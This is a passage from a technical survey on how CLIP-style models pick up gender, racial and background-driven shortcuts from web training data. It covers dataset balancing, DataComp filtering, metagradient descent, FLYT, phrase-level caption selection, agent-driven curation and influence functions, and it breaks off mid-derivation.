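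The labels support the second premise, at least for some associations. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than expected from their overall share, and people the classifier labeled as Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often.

To find out whether CLIP absorbs such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues took words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they collected the pairs whose captions contained it and whose images showed only women or only men. The share showing women was their measure of bias in the data. For the model's bias towards a word $c$, they took the word's average similarity to a set of images of women, $\bar s_{\text{women}}(c)$, and to a set of images of men, $\bar s_{\text{men}}(c)$, and calculated

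$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_{\text{women}}(c)-\bar s_{\text{men}}(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of the word's similarities to all of these images. A positive $d(c)$ means that the word lies closer to the images of women. Girrbach and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the share in the data. Across 2,261 words, the line explained 71% of the variation when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with images from two other collections. Allowing a curve instead of a line added only one to three percentage points. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related data, gave 63% and 64%, which suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to CLIP's loss.

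Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That figure describes how bias varies between words. Co-occurrence counts explain much of why "sailor" leans further towards men than "client" does, but balancing the pairs for "sailor" would not necessarily remove 60–70% of that word's bias.

The result favours the third premise. The share of women counts every pair equally, so it should be a poor predictor if a handful of unusual pairs determined the bias of each word. Such pairs could still explain some of the 30–40% of the variation that the line doesn't, but so could indirect associations. If "sailor" often appears in captions with another word that is biased towards men, "sailor" can acquire some of that bias without any change in its own counts.

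Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their evidence is correlational. An existing CLIP model had filtered the pairs in LAION-400M, and some associations may have passed from that model into the data. A similar analysis of race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

How diffuse an association is also depends on how common the word is. The analysis included words with as few as 100 captions. If 80 of those captions go with images of men and 20 with images of women, deleting 60 of the pairs with men produces an even split. For a word that rare, the cause can be spread over most of the relevant pairs and still involve very few of them.

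### What changes from one corpus to another

If bias comes from counts over the whole corpus, models trained on different corpora should differ in their biases. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained with the same objective but on LAION. At equal model size and number of pairs, the LAION models showed less gender skew and more racial skew than CLIP on balanced sets of faces. Enlarging the LAION data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased the bias.

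That increase is hard to explain if the bias comes from a fixed handful of bad pairs, which would make up a smaller share of the larger corpus. It makes sense if the additional pairs repeat the same associations. But the two corpora differ in many ways, so comparing them can't identify which pairs were responsible. Skew also depended on the model, since a larger image encoder reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP but increased both kinds of skew in OpenCLIP.

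Reliance on backgrounds seems to vary less between corpora. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models on their images of objects with edited backgrounds. Four of the models had the same architecture and image resolution but learned from different collections: OpenAI's, LAION-2B, DataComp-1B and DFN-2B. The background drove between 15.7% and 17.1% of their errors. The share varied more when the object was small, from 29.6% to 35.5%, and was highest for the LAION-2B model. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their wider comparison that curated training data reduce reliance on the background, but the results for these four models offer little support for that.

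An error that appears in models trained on four different collections is unlikely to depend on a few odd pairs in any one of them. However, the collections all come from the web, and several may contain some of the same pairs.

### Retraining on balanced data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went further and changed the data. They wanted to break the link between gender and occupation in WebLI, a large collection of web pairs, and then train CLIP on what was left. Their algorithm gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. The weights must satisfy

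$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\right]\right|\le\epsilon_D\quad\text{and}\quad\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\right]\right|\le\epsilon_R$$

as nearly as possible. Here $s_k$ is 1 if the pair involves group $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_k$ is the share that group should have, and $y_r$ is 1 if the pair involves occupation $r$. The constants $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_R$ are small tolerances. The left-hand condition removes the link between group and occupation, and the right-hand one sets the overall share of each group.

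Suppose there are 100 pairs about nurses, 90 with women and 10 with men, and the target share is one half. With a tolerance of zero, the left-hand condition requires the total weight of the women's pairs to equal that of the men's. If all 10 men's pairs stay, only 10 of the women's can, so 80 of the 100 nurse pairs must be removed. Across the whole dataset, the algorithm removed only about 10% of the pairs, presumably because most web pairs don't involve any of the occupations. That is still about 100 million pairs out of a billion.

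Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion pairs and with three seeds per setting. Balancing the data reduced the association between gender and occupation. CLIP might still link the two indirectly, for example associating pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. So the researchers had a language model suggest related cues, such as "computer" and "briefcase", and removed the link between these and gender as well. This left a stronger association between gender and occupation than balancing occupations alone did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

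Another experiment used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but with a different loss, and data with the poorly matched pairs already filtered out. The researchers showed the model an image of a man and an image of a woman and had it choose which one was, for example, the nurse. The table shows the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

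| Test images | Original data | Balanced data | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough for fair behaviour.

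These falls are smaller than we would expect if CLIP simply copied the association from the data, because the balanced data should have had hardly any of it left. Some of the remaining bias may have come through indirect routes. Errors in the automatic gender and occupation labels would also leave part of the association in the data. The table may understate what balancing can achieve, because the SigLIP experiment used the version that also balanced the related cues, and that version had done worse on occupations in the CLIP experiments.

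The comparison model was trained on the full data. A strict test of repair would have used one trained after randomly removing 10% of the pairs, though random removal seems unlikely to weaken the link between gender and occupation. The balanced CLIP models were also no worse than the original ones at telling men from women, so the improvement did not come from losing that ability.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models on the original data and then switched to balanced data, or did the reverse. The models' general preference for "man" over "woman" on ImageNet photographs depended mostly on the data they saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The link between gender and occupation instead strengthened or weakened gradually with the proportion of training on each dataset, whichever came first. This gradual change is what we would expect if the third premise were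 true, although a few thousand influential pairs scattered through the original data could have produced a similar result.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) deleted pairs to test their suspicion that CLIP did well on unusual test sets because LAION contained many similar images. They removed the images that most resembled these test sets, until the closest images left were no more similar to the test sets than the closest in ImageNet's training set, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall.

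That was in effect a breaking test, and the correct associations mostly survived it. CLIP must have learned them from a wider range of pairs than the closest look-alikes, and it may learn wrong associations in the same way. But similarity was a poor guide to influence in the MS COCO experiment, so deleting better-chosen pairs from LAION might have broken more of the correct associations.

### Which errors have a cause that deletion can remove?

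Deleting pairs can repair an association only if the pairs behind it are poorly balanced. *From What to How* gives some idea of how often this is so. Its failure cases come from one CLIP model and a fifth of the ImageNet training images. The table shows the number of failures of each kind and how much a range of CLIP models improved with fuller class descriptions. Improvement is the change in the probability that a true image of the class gets a higher similarity than a misleading one.

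| Kind of error | Cases | Change with fuller descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 |

Ambiguous words and compound nouns account for two-thirds of the cases. Each case is a distinct failure that a person confirmed, so the counts don't show how many images each failure affects. It is also unclear whether the 57 spurious cues include the 50 that the evaluation reuses from earlier research.

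For ambiguous words, there are no incorrect pairs to delete. The caption "crane" is correct for a picture of either the bird or the machine. Deleting the machine pictures would raise accuracy on ImageNet's bird class, but only by stopping CLIP from learning an ordinary meaning of the word. A fuller class description takes less work and is more effective.

Compound nouns raise a similar problem. CLIP may match a picture to "Egyptian cat" because the picture fits one of the two words, and the pairs from which it learned each word separately are probably fine. Fuller descriptions helped less here, perhaps because the model combines words poorly. If so, the fault is at least partly in how it represents phrases, which deleting pairs would not obviously improve.

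Errors from text in images and from spurious visual cues are better candidates for being spread over the corpus. Fuller descriptions reduced the errors from text but had no measurable effect on those from spurious cues. The second result is what one would expect if the model has learned sand, for example, as part of the meaning of "camel", because a longer description still contains that word.

Even when an error comes from a spurious cue, there may be no harmful training pairs to remove if the corpus lacks counterexamples. For instance, CLIP could have trouble with yellow eggplants because its training data contains almost none.

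### How much of CounterAnimal's gap comes from the background?

When a shortcut has a removable cause, the possible gain from removing it depends on how many errors the shortcut produces. CounterAnimal seemed to show that shortcuts produce many. Wang and colleagues took its photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations. CLIP was less accurate on photographs with less common backgrounds than on those with common ones, and they attributed this gap to the backgrounds. Two later analyses suggest that much of it has other causes.

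Rubinstein and colleagues reasoned that if the background caused the whole gap, hiding it should make the gap disappear. They found the outline of the animal, replaced everything outside it with grey, and cropped the picture to fit. For one CLIP model, the gap between the two groups of photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. By this measure, the background was responsible for 6.5 points, or 43% of the gap. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input alongside the whole picture. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, or by 11%.

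The true share probably lies between these figures. Cropping enlarges the animal and hides its surroundings, so 43% may overstate the background's effect. AlphaCLIP can still use the background, so 11% may understate it. A large gap remained with both methods, and Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs with less common backgrounds may simply be harder.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The CLIP model they examined mislabelled 32.1% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6% of the others. According to their maps of which image regions influenced the predictions, the background caused 6.23% of the errors in the first group and 7.26% in the second. They stress how close these shares are. But the second group had more errors overall, so background errors affected about 2.0% of photographs in the first group and 3.4% in the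 second. This 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. It is probably an underestimate, since the method misses small contributions from the background.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest pose, viewpoint and the size of the animal as other causes. Flamingos, for example, stand in different poses in the two groups. To separate these factors, they built COVAR, a set of 396,000 images that adds changes in viewpoint, size and position to their edited backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model was right on 52.2% of the images in which only the background had changed. Its accuracy fell to 26.1% when the viewpoint also changed and to 25.0% when the size also changed, but mirroring the image made no difference. The images are edited, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real photographs.

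The effects of size and background are hard to separate completely. In the same model, the share of errors caused by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% when the size changed, but only to 16.8% when the viewpoint changed. A distant camel fills less of the picture, so the desert fills more. Deleting sand pairs could therefore still repair some of the errors that occur when animals appear small.

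The largest source of errors on CounterAnimal is confusion between similar species, which has little to do with training pairs that have misleading backgrounds. To tell a chimpanzee from a siamang, CLIP probably needs more pictures of both with accurate captions. Deleting pairs could help if many of the existing captions name the wrong animal, but neither re-analysis checked the training data for this.

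A deletion that completely removed the background shortcut would therefore close between a tenth and two-fifths of CounterAnimal's gap. Researchers who judged the deletion by overall accuracy on that test could easily mistake a successful repair for a failure.

### Deleting a recognisable type of pair

Many pairs may teach an association, as the diffuse view holds, but removing it may still be easier than that view suggests. The 9,000 camel pairs in the example are 90% of all camel pairs but only about 0.002% of a corpus of 400 million. They are also easy to describe, so a text search can find captions that mention camels and an image model can pick out the pictures with sand.

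An association can be spread over the pairs about its subject and still be confined to one part of the corpus. In their work on D3M, Jain and colleagues had some success deleting whole subgroups of faces that a person could describe. The balancing experiments applied a similar idea to CLIP-type models at a realistic scale and reduced the bias.

If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had a shortcut like the camel's, an even split for all of them would take at most 9 million deletions, or 2.25% of 400 million pairs, but each class would lose 90% of its examples. That loss is a bigger obstacle than the size of the corpus. An alternative is to keep every pair and show the model the 500 camel pairs without sand 19 times as often. This also gives an even split, but the model would see the same 500 pictures repeatedly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues considered giving pairs extra weight but chose deletion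 because earlier studies had found that deletion tends to work better.

Deleting by type also requires someone to name the cue in advance. Sand is an obvious guess for camels, but a person might never think of the cues behind other errors. The pilot example also shows that an association can return through pairs that mention neither the subject nor the cue. Attribution scores could help even if the cause is diffuse, because the highest-scoring pairs might show what type of pair to look for, and a search could then find the rest.

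Text in images is a promising case for this approach because it is common in LAION and software can detect it without identifying the picture's subject.

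## The view that the whole training set should be chosen afresh

Deleting one type of pair, such as camels on sand, repairs at most one kind of error. *From What to How* documented more than 220 failure cases, and for each one someone would have to identify the cause, find the pairs, retrain the model and check that the deletion had not introduced new errors. The alternative is to choose all the training pairs by a rule that makes the model better overall, rather than trying to fix individual errors.

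There is a good case for choosing the whole training set afresh. Many web captions have little to do with their pictures, and such pairs may harm every class a little, so removing them could correct errors that nobody has noticed. Training time is also limited, and removing placeholder images leaves more of it for useful pictures, such as those of camels. A rule for the whole set can also use rare pairs more often, which may help when an error comes from a shortage of examples, as CLIP's trouble with yellow eggplants might.

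However, "better overall" is an average, and an average can rise while a particular error stays exactly as it was.

### A benchmark that varies only the data

*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a competition to compare rules of this kind. Participants choose the training pairs, while the model, the training code and the amount of training stay fixed. Machine-learning benchmarks usually do the reverse, fixing the dataset and letting researchers change the model. Participants then test the trained model on 38 tasks without training it further. The tasks include ImageNet and several of its variants, satellite images, tissue samples, and matching pictures with captions. A dataset's overall score is the average over all 38 tasks.

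The pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion images with alt-text, the short description that a page's code can attach to an image. They tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. After removing explicit material and near-copies of the test images, they drew a pool of 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest. They also made three smaller pools, each a random subset of this one, so that groups with less computing power can take part.

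| Scale | Pairs in the pool | Image encoder | Computation relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.8 million | ViT-B/32 | 1 |
| Medium | 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 10 |
| Large | 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 | about 270 |
| Extra large | 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 | about 11,600 |

The encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. In their names, L means a bigger network than B, and a lower final number means smaller patches. A run at the small scale took four hours on one A100 graphics processor, while a run at the largest scale took 81 hours on 512 of them.

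At every scale, training uses as many pairs as the pool contains, counting repeats, however few the participant keeps. Someone who keeps half the pool therefore trains on each pair twice. This rule specifies how to retrain on a smaller dataset and gives datasets of different sizes the same amount of training.

### How much to remove

One of the simplest rules in DataComp is the CLIP-score filter. It uses one of OpenAI's trained CLIP models to compute the similarity between each image and its caption, then keeps the pairs with the highest similarities. The filter should keep a photograph of a camel captioned "camel at the waterhole", but it will probably remove the same photograph if the caption is a camera's file name.

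Gadre and colleagues varied the share of pairs they kept. These are the results at the large scale, with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model doing the scoring:

| Share kept | Times the model sees each pair | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval score | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 45.9% | 0.419 | 0.437 |
| 50% | 2 | 54.8% | 0.469 | 0.528 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 56.4% | 0.468 | 0.529 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 57.8% | 0.466 | 0.529 |
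| 20% | 5 | 57.0% | 0.455 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 10 | 52.8% | 0.413 | 0.486 |

Keeping only 30% of the pool raised ImageNet accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. Keeping less gave worse results, presumably because the filter had started to remove useful pairs and the model was seeing the rest too often. The best share to keep also depends on the task. ImageNet accuracy peaked at 30%, but retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption, did slightly better at 50%.

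Random removal did not produce these gains. Training on a random half of the pool gave an ImageNet accuracy of 45.3%, against 54.8% for the half with the highest CLIP scores. Even a random tenth gave 42.6%, only 3.3 points below the whole pool. Since a model can lose a random 90% of its pairs and perform almost as well, most of what it learns must come from patterns that many pairs share. This fits the diffuse view, at least for the correct associations that account for most of ImageNet accuracy.

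Gadre and colleagues did better still by combining the CLIP score with a filter based on image content. They sorted the images into 100,000 clusters and kept only the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images. At the large scale, a model trained on the pairs that passed both filters reached 63.1% on ImageNet. At the largest scale, the same combination left 1.4 billion pairs, a dataset called DataComp-1B. A model trained on it reached 79.2%, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the unfiltered pool. OpenAI's model of the same size, trained on its own 400 million pairs with the same amount of computation, reached 75.5%.

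The second filter uses information about the test. It favours pairs whose images look like ImageNet's training images, which show the same 1,000 classes as its test images. Later methods have taken this idea much further.

### Metagradient descent

A CLIP score depends on how well a caption fits its picture and doesn't estimate how training on the pair would affect the finished model. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate that effect directly. They choose a target set of images, then search for the training set that gives the lowest loss on those images.

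For each pair $i$ in the pool, let $c_i$ be the number of copies in the training set. These counts are whole numbers, so it isn't possible to take a derivative with respect to them. Engstrom and colleagues get around this with a continuous weight $z_i$ for each pair, which they add to the training loss at a single step:

$$L_{\text{step}}=L_{\text{batch}}+\sum_i z_i\,\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$. All the weights are zero, so the extra term changes nothing about the training, but the derivative with respect to each weight still exists. The procedure is as follows:

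1. Start with a randomly chosen training set and train CLIP on it.
2. Measure the finished model's loss $\phi$ on the target set.
3. Calculate $g_i=\partial\phi/\partial z_i$ for the candidate pairs. This derivative is the metagradient. If it is positive, a little more of pair $i$ would have raised the final loss, and if it is negative, a little more would have lowered it.
4. Remove one copy of each pair with a positive $g_i$ and add one copy of each pair with a negative $g_i$. No count can go below zero.
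5. Train a new model from scratch on the changed dataset and repeat.

Suppose three pairs have derivatives of +0.002, −0.001 and −0.004, and the training set contains one copy of the first, one of the second and none of the third. After the update it contains zero, two and one. Only the signs of the derivatives matter here. In the CLIP experiment, Engstrom and colleagues updated one eighth of the pool at a time, and found that choosing the pairs with the most extreme derivatives worked better than choosing pairs at random.

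Calculating $g_i$ is hard because a change at one training step affects every later step. Working backwards through the steps would normally require the model's state at each one, and storing them all would take far too much space. Engstrom and colleagues instead save a few states and rerun short stretches of training to recover the rest. For a run of 3,125 steps, the length used at the small scale, their formulas allow a version that stores about 45 states at a time and takes about as much computation as four training runs.

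This approach has two advantages over the attribution scores that Park and colleagues calculated with TRAK. First, Engstrom and colleagues use a more elaborate formula for CLIP than the one above, with a pair's weight also appearing in the denominators of the other pairs' losses. The derivative therefore includes the pair's role as a negative, which TRAK leaves out. Second, they recalculate the derivative after every update, so metagradient descent can reverse a change that turns out badly, whereas a single round of scoring relies on the assumption that the effects of many deletions add up.

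The derivative $g_i$ is exact, but it measures only the effect of slightly increasing a pair's weight late in training, because the weights in the CLIP experiment entered at step 2,800 of 3,125. Engstrom and colleagues use it to estimate the effect of adding the pair throughout training. That estimate could be misleading for a pair that matters mainly at the start, when the model is first learning what a camel looks like.

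On DataComp's small scale, metagradient descent overtook the previous best method, EcoDatum, within a few updates and ended up beating it by about as much as EcoDatum had beaten no filtering. The target set partly explains this large improvement. Many of DataComp's tasks come with spare labelled images that are not part of the test, and Engstrom and colleagues took target images from these for 27 of the 38 tasks. The gain is real, because they kept the test images out of the procedure and used a separate validation set to choose its settings. The result shows how well the method can prepare a model for tasks known in advance, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on unforeseen tasks.

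This dependence on a target could be an advantage for repairing errors. A researcher could replace the target set with photographs of camels on grass, and the same procedure would search for training data that reduce the error on them. But a target of only a few hundred photographs might lead to overfitting. In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues selected data for a language model by adjusting 270,679 counts to suit a few dozen target examples. As the updates continued, the loss on those examples fell further and further below the loss on new ones.

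### Learning to score pairs with FLYT

Metagradient descent finds a separate count for every pair in the pool, so it gives no count for a pair outside it. Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, instead train a model to rate pairs. Their method, FLYT, also uses a CLIP model that learns from those pairs.

In each step, the scoring model rates a batch of web pairs, and a softmax turns the ratings into weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The CLIP model then takes one training step on a weighted version of its usual loss. In the direction from images to captions, this is

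$$-\sum_i w_i\log\frac{w_i\,e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}$$

A pair with a low weight has little influence as either a positive or a negative, and a weight of zero has the same effect as leaving the pair out of the batch. Next, the updated CLIP model classifies a batch of ImageNet training images. Shechter and Carmon calculate how its loss on these images would change with the weights, and adjust the scoring model to give higher ratings to pairs that lowered the loss. FLYT measures a pair's effect after only one training step, which is much simpler than following it to the end of training.

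They worked mainly at DataComp's medium scale. The first two rows of the table show Gadre and colleagues' results with the complete pool.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 17.6% | 0.258 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 27.3% | 0.328 |
| FLYT alone | 31.6% | 0.323 |
| FLYT combined with other scores | 35.9% | 0.371 |
| The same, with repeated sampling | 40.1% | 0.375 |

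FLYT alone beat the CLIP-score filter by 4.3 points on ImageNet, the task FLYT had learned from, but was slightly worse on average. Most of the final result came from two additions. The first combined twelve scores, including FLYT's own and several from earlier filters, using weights learned in the same way. The second let good pairs appear many times. Shechter and Carmon draw pairs at random with probabilities based on their scores, and subtract a small penalty from a pair's score each time it is drawn. With a penalty of 0.15, each draw makes the pair about 14% less likely to be drawn again relative to the others. The final dataset had 25.67 million different pairs, which appeared in training five times each on average and up to 56 times.

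That matters for the idea of balancing the camel pairs by showing those without sand 19 times as often. A model trained on data with even more repetition did very well, so repetition that heavy need not be harmful. But a higher penalty, which reduced repetition and increased variety, raised the average score from 0.375 to 0.378, while lowering ImageNet accuracy from 40.1% to 39.5%.

The 40.1% was 1.9 points above the best earlier entry on DataComp's medium leaderboard. At the small scale, Shechter and Carmon's method averaged 0.185, against 0.182 for EcoDatum. They did not compare it with metagradient descent, which would have scored roughly 0.23 if its lead over EcoDatum was as large as Engstrom and colleagues describe. That comparison would be uneven, though, because Shechter and Carmon used ImageNet as their target, while Engstrom and colleagues had images from 27 tasks.

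### Selecting captions phrase by phrase

All of these rules give each pair a single score. A caption such as "a camel lying beside a red tent" can get a high CLIP score just because the picture shows a camel, even if there is no tent. In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) argue that scoring pairs this way limits what CLIP can learn about attributes and relations, such as which object is red and what lies beside what.

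Go and colleagues tested how much filtering helps by keeping between 50% and 100% of 2.2 million pairs from CC3M, ranked by CLIP score. Performance on SugarCrepe, a test in which the model has to tell a correct caption from a slightly altered one, rose from 57.69% with all the pairs to 58.34% with the top 70%, then fell to 57.92% with the top 50%. They conclude that stricter filtering by overall similarity stops helping once the obvious mismatches are gone. In DataComp, stricter filtering kept improving ImageNet performance until only 30% of the pairs were left. The two datasets probably differ because CC3M's creators had already cleaned its captions. The differences within the CC3M experiment are very small, and each result comes from one training run, so it is uncertain exactly where filtering stops helping.

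To look inside captions, Go and colleagues replace the main word of a phrase with a nonsense word and measure how far the similarity between image and caption falls:

$$\Delta_j=s(I,T)-s(I,\tilde T_j)$$

$T$ is the original caption for image $I$, and $\tilde T_j$ is the caption with phrase $j$ altered. If replacing "tent" with a nonsense word lowers the similarity from 0.28 to 0.24, the phrase scores 0.04. If the similarity doesn't change, the word contributed nothing to the match. The nonsense word has the same number of tokens (the pieces into which CLIP splits text) as the original and keeps features such as a plural ending, so the drop mostly reflects the lost meaning. Go and colleagues average the drops for each caption. They take the 70% of pairs with the highest overall similarity, then keep those with the highest average drops, leaving half the original data.

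The table compares the result with three other training sets. "Relations" is the part of the VL-CheckList benchmark that tests relations between objects. Each figure is the mean of two training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Training data | Relations | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 37.71 ± 0.43 | 57.78 ± 0.09 |
| Random half | 39.15 ± 0.50 | 57.56 ± 0.33 |
| Half with the best overall similarity | 38.62 ± 0.02 | 57.99 ± 0.43 |
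| Half chosen by phrase | 39.62 ± 0.12 | 58.49 ± 0.45 |

Go and colleagues emphasise the gain of 1.91 points on relations over the full dataset. But a random half gained 1.44 points, so choosing by phrase added only 0.47, about a quarter of the gain and about the size of the random half's standard deviation. The SugarCrepe gain is stronger evidence for the method, since random halving did not help there, but two runs aren't enough to be confident about a difference of less than one point.

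The phrase method also improved NegCLIP, a variant of CLIP that trains on deliberately altered captions. NegCLIP's score on relations rose from 37.72 to 41.56. The only comparison was with training on the full dataset, so some of the gain may again have come from using half the data.

### Curation by an AI agent

Choosing among so many rules takes a lot of trial and error. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave that work to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. In each round, an agent inspected the pool, wrote a script to select data, submitted the selection for training, and received the resulting scores before trying again. It could not change the model or the training recipe.

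On DataComp's small scale, Anthropic's agent Claude Code reached an average score of 0.166 within ten rounds. In the same setup, the CLIP-score filter got 0.147, the full pool 0.134 and a random half 0.125. Some of the agent's lead could be luck, since it saw the test scores after every round and Kang and colleagues counted the best one. But if repeated runs vary by about 0.003, as they did for the CLIP-score filter, the best of ten equally good attempts would score only about 0.005 above their average, much less than the agent's 0.019 lead over the filter.

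Kang and colleagues looked more closely at how agents search in a different task, selecting training data for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Claude Code tried a new type of rule in only 27% of its rounds. In most of the others, it adjusted details such as the proportions of different data sources. When the researchers required it to adapt a published method in every round, that share rose to 67%, and the best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9.

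In one version of the LLaVA experiment, the agent had to examine the model's wrong answers, name a type of failure, find related training examples and rewrite them with another model's help. This resembles targeted repair, except that the agent rewrote examples instead of deleting them. The average score rose to 34.7, compared with 32.6 for a simpler rewriting method. But Kang and colleagues report averages over eight benchmarks, which don't show whether the failures the agent named became less common.

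### Links that no longer work

Gadre and colleagues reported a score of 0.173 for the same CLIP-score filter that scored 0.147 when Kang and colleagues ran it. The agent's score of 0.166 beats only the lower of these. It is unclear why the results differ, but missing data is a plausible reason.

DataComp distributes its pools as lists of web addresses, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. Some of the images have since disappeared or changed. Engstrom and colleagues could get only about 80% of the small pool, and Shechter and Carmon got 119 million of the 128 million pairs in the medium one.

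Losing pairs hurts a filtered dataset more than an unfiltered one, because the filtered dataset is smaller. In Gadre and colleagues' small-scale runs, removing a random quarter of the unfiltered pool did no harm. The top 30% by CLIP score (3.8 million pairs) scored 0.173, but the top 20% (2.6 million pairs) scored 0.151. A shrunken pool could therefore lower the filter's score while barely changing the unfiltered score, which is the pattern in Kang and colleagues' results.

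Shechter and Carmon retrained models at the medium scale on other groups' published selections, using only the pairs they could still download, and accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. That is enough to change the ranking of methods with similar scores, so comparisons between entries from different years are reliable only when the gaps are large. Missing pairs also affect attempts to trace errors in older models, because some of the pairs responsible may no longer exist.

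### Does a higher average repair an error?

The main results of these five papers are accuracy on ImageNet, averages over many tasks, or scores for broad abilities such as understanding relations. None of these results compare reliance on a specific shortcut, such as the link between camels and sand, before and after the data was changed.

Almost nothing can be learned from an average about an error this small. ImageNet has 50 test images per class. If ten of the camels stood on grass and the model got four of them wrong, correcting all four would raise ImageNet accuracy by 0.008 percentage points and the average over 38 tasks by about 0.0002. The CLIP-score filter raised that average by 9.2 points at the large scale, which could have happened whether or not those four errors were corrected.

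Filtering might still repair the error as a side effect. If accuracy on camels on grass rises from 50% to 60%, and doesn't with random removal, that counts as a repair. But if accuracy on camels on sand also rises from 80% to 90%, the model has become better at recognising camels without relying any less on the background. To distinguish a general improvement from a reduced reliance on the background, researchers would have to report both accuracies and the gap between them.

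DataComp's closest equivalent to such a comparison is a group of six ImageNet variants, including sketches and ObjectNet, a collection designed to control for bias. At the large scale, the unfiltered model scored 45.9% on ImageNet and averaged 37.8% on the variants. The model trained on the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score reached 57.8% and 47.4%. Accuracy on the variants was 82% of ImageNet accuracy in both cases. Filtering therefore seems to have improved the model generally rather than removed particular shortcuts, although the variants change so many things at once that an effect on backgrounds alone could go unnoticed.

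Agarwal and colleagues found something similar in finished models. The background caused about the same share of errors in the model trained on DataComp-1B as in those trained on three other collections. If the models trained on better data made fewer errors overall, they also made fewer errors caused by the background, roughly in proportion.

Filtering could even strengthen a shortcut. The CLIP model that scores the pairs may already have learned the shortcut, in which case it will give camels on grass lower similarities to the word "camel". In the earlier example, 9,500 of the 10,000 camel pairs have sand. If the filter keeps 40% of the pairs with sand and 20% of those without, 3,800 and 100 remain, and the share with sand rises from 95% to 97.4%. Because the filter also removes bad captions, the new model might recognise more camels in total while depending more heavily on sand. Choosing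 pairs that resemble ImageNet would have a similar effect if most of ImageNet's camels stand on sand.

DataComp would make this easy to check. A researcher could train one model on a filtered set and another on a random set of the same size, then test both on photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. Models trained at the small scale would be too weak, since even the best of Shechter and Carmon's gets only 8% on ImageNet and would misclassify most camels against any background. A medium-scale run can produce a model that classifies 40% of ImageNet correctly, and would need about 40 hours on one A100, judging by the ratio of computation.

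## Whether attribution scores pick the right pairs

Targeted removal depends on accurate attribution scores because it requires knowing which pairs cause a given error, whereas a filter can improve CLIP without that knowledge. If the error is localized, the scores have to rank a few hundred pairs near the top of a list that may contain hundreds of millions. If it is diffuse, they at least have to indicate what type of pair to look for.

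Counterfactual retraining is the surest way to find out how a pair affects the model, but doing it for every pair in CLIP's original corpus would take 400 million training runs. Influence functions use one trained model to estimate the result of retraining.

### The classical influence function

Suppose a model's training loss is a sum with one term per example, $\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. To delete example $m$ gradually, we can multiply its term by $1+\epsilon$ and let $\epsilon$ go from 0 to −1:

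$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left[\sum_i\ell(z_i;\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z_m;\theta)\right]$$

The gradient of the loss is zero at a minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the weights begin to move:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_m;\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Deletion means $\epsilon=-1$, which reverses the sign, so an output $f$ should change by about

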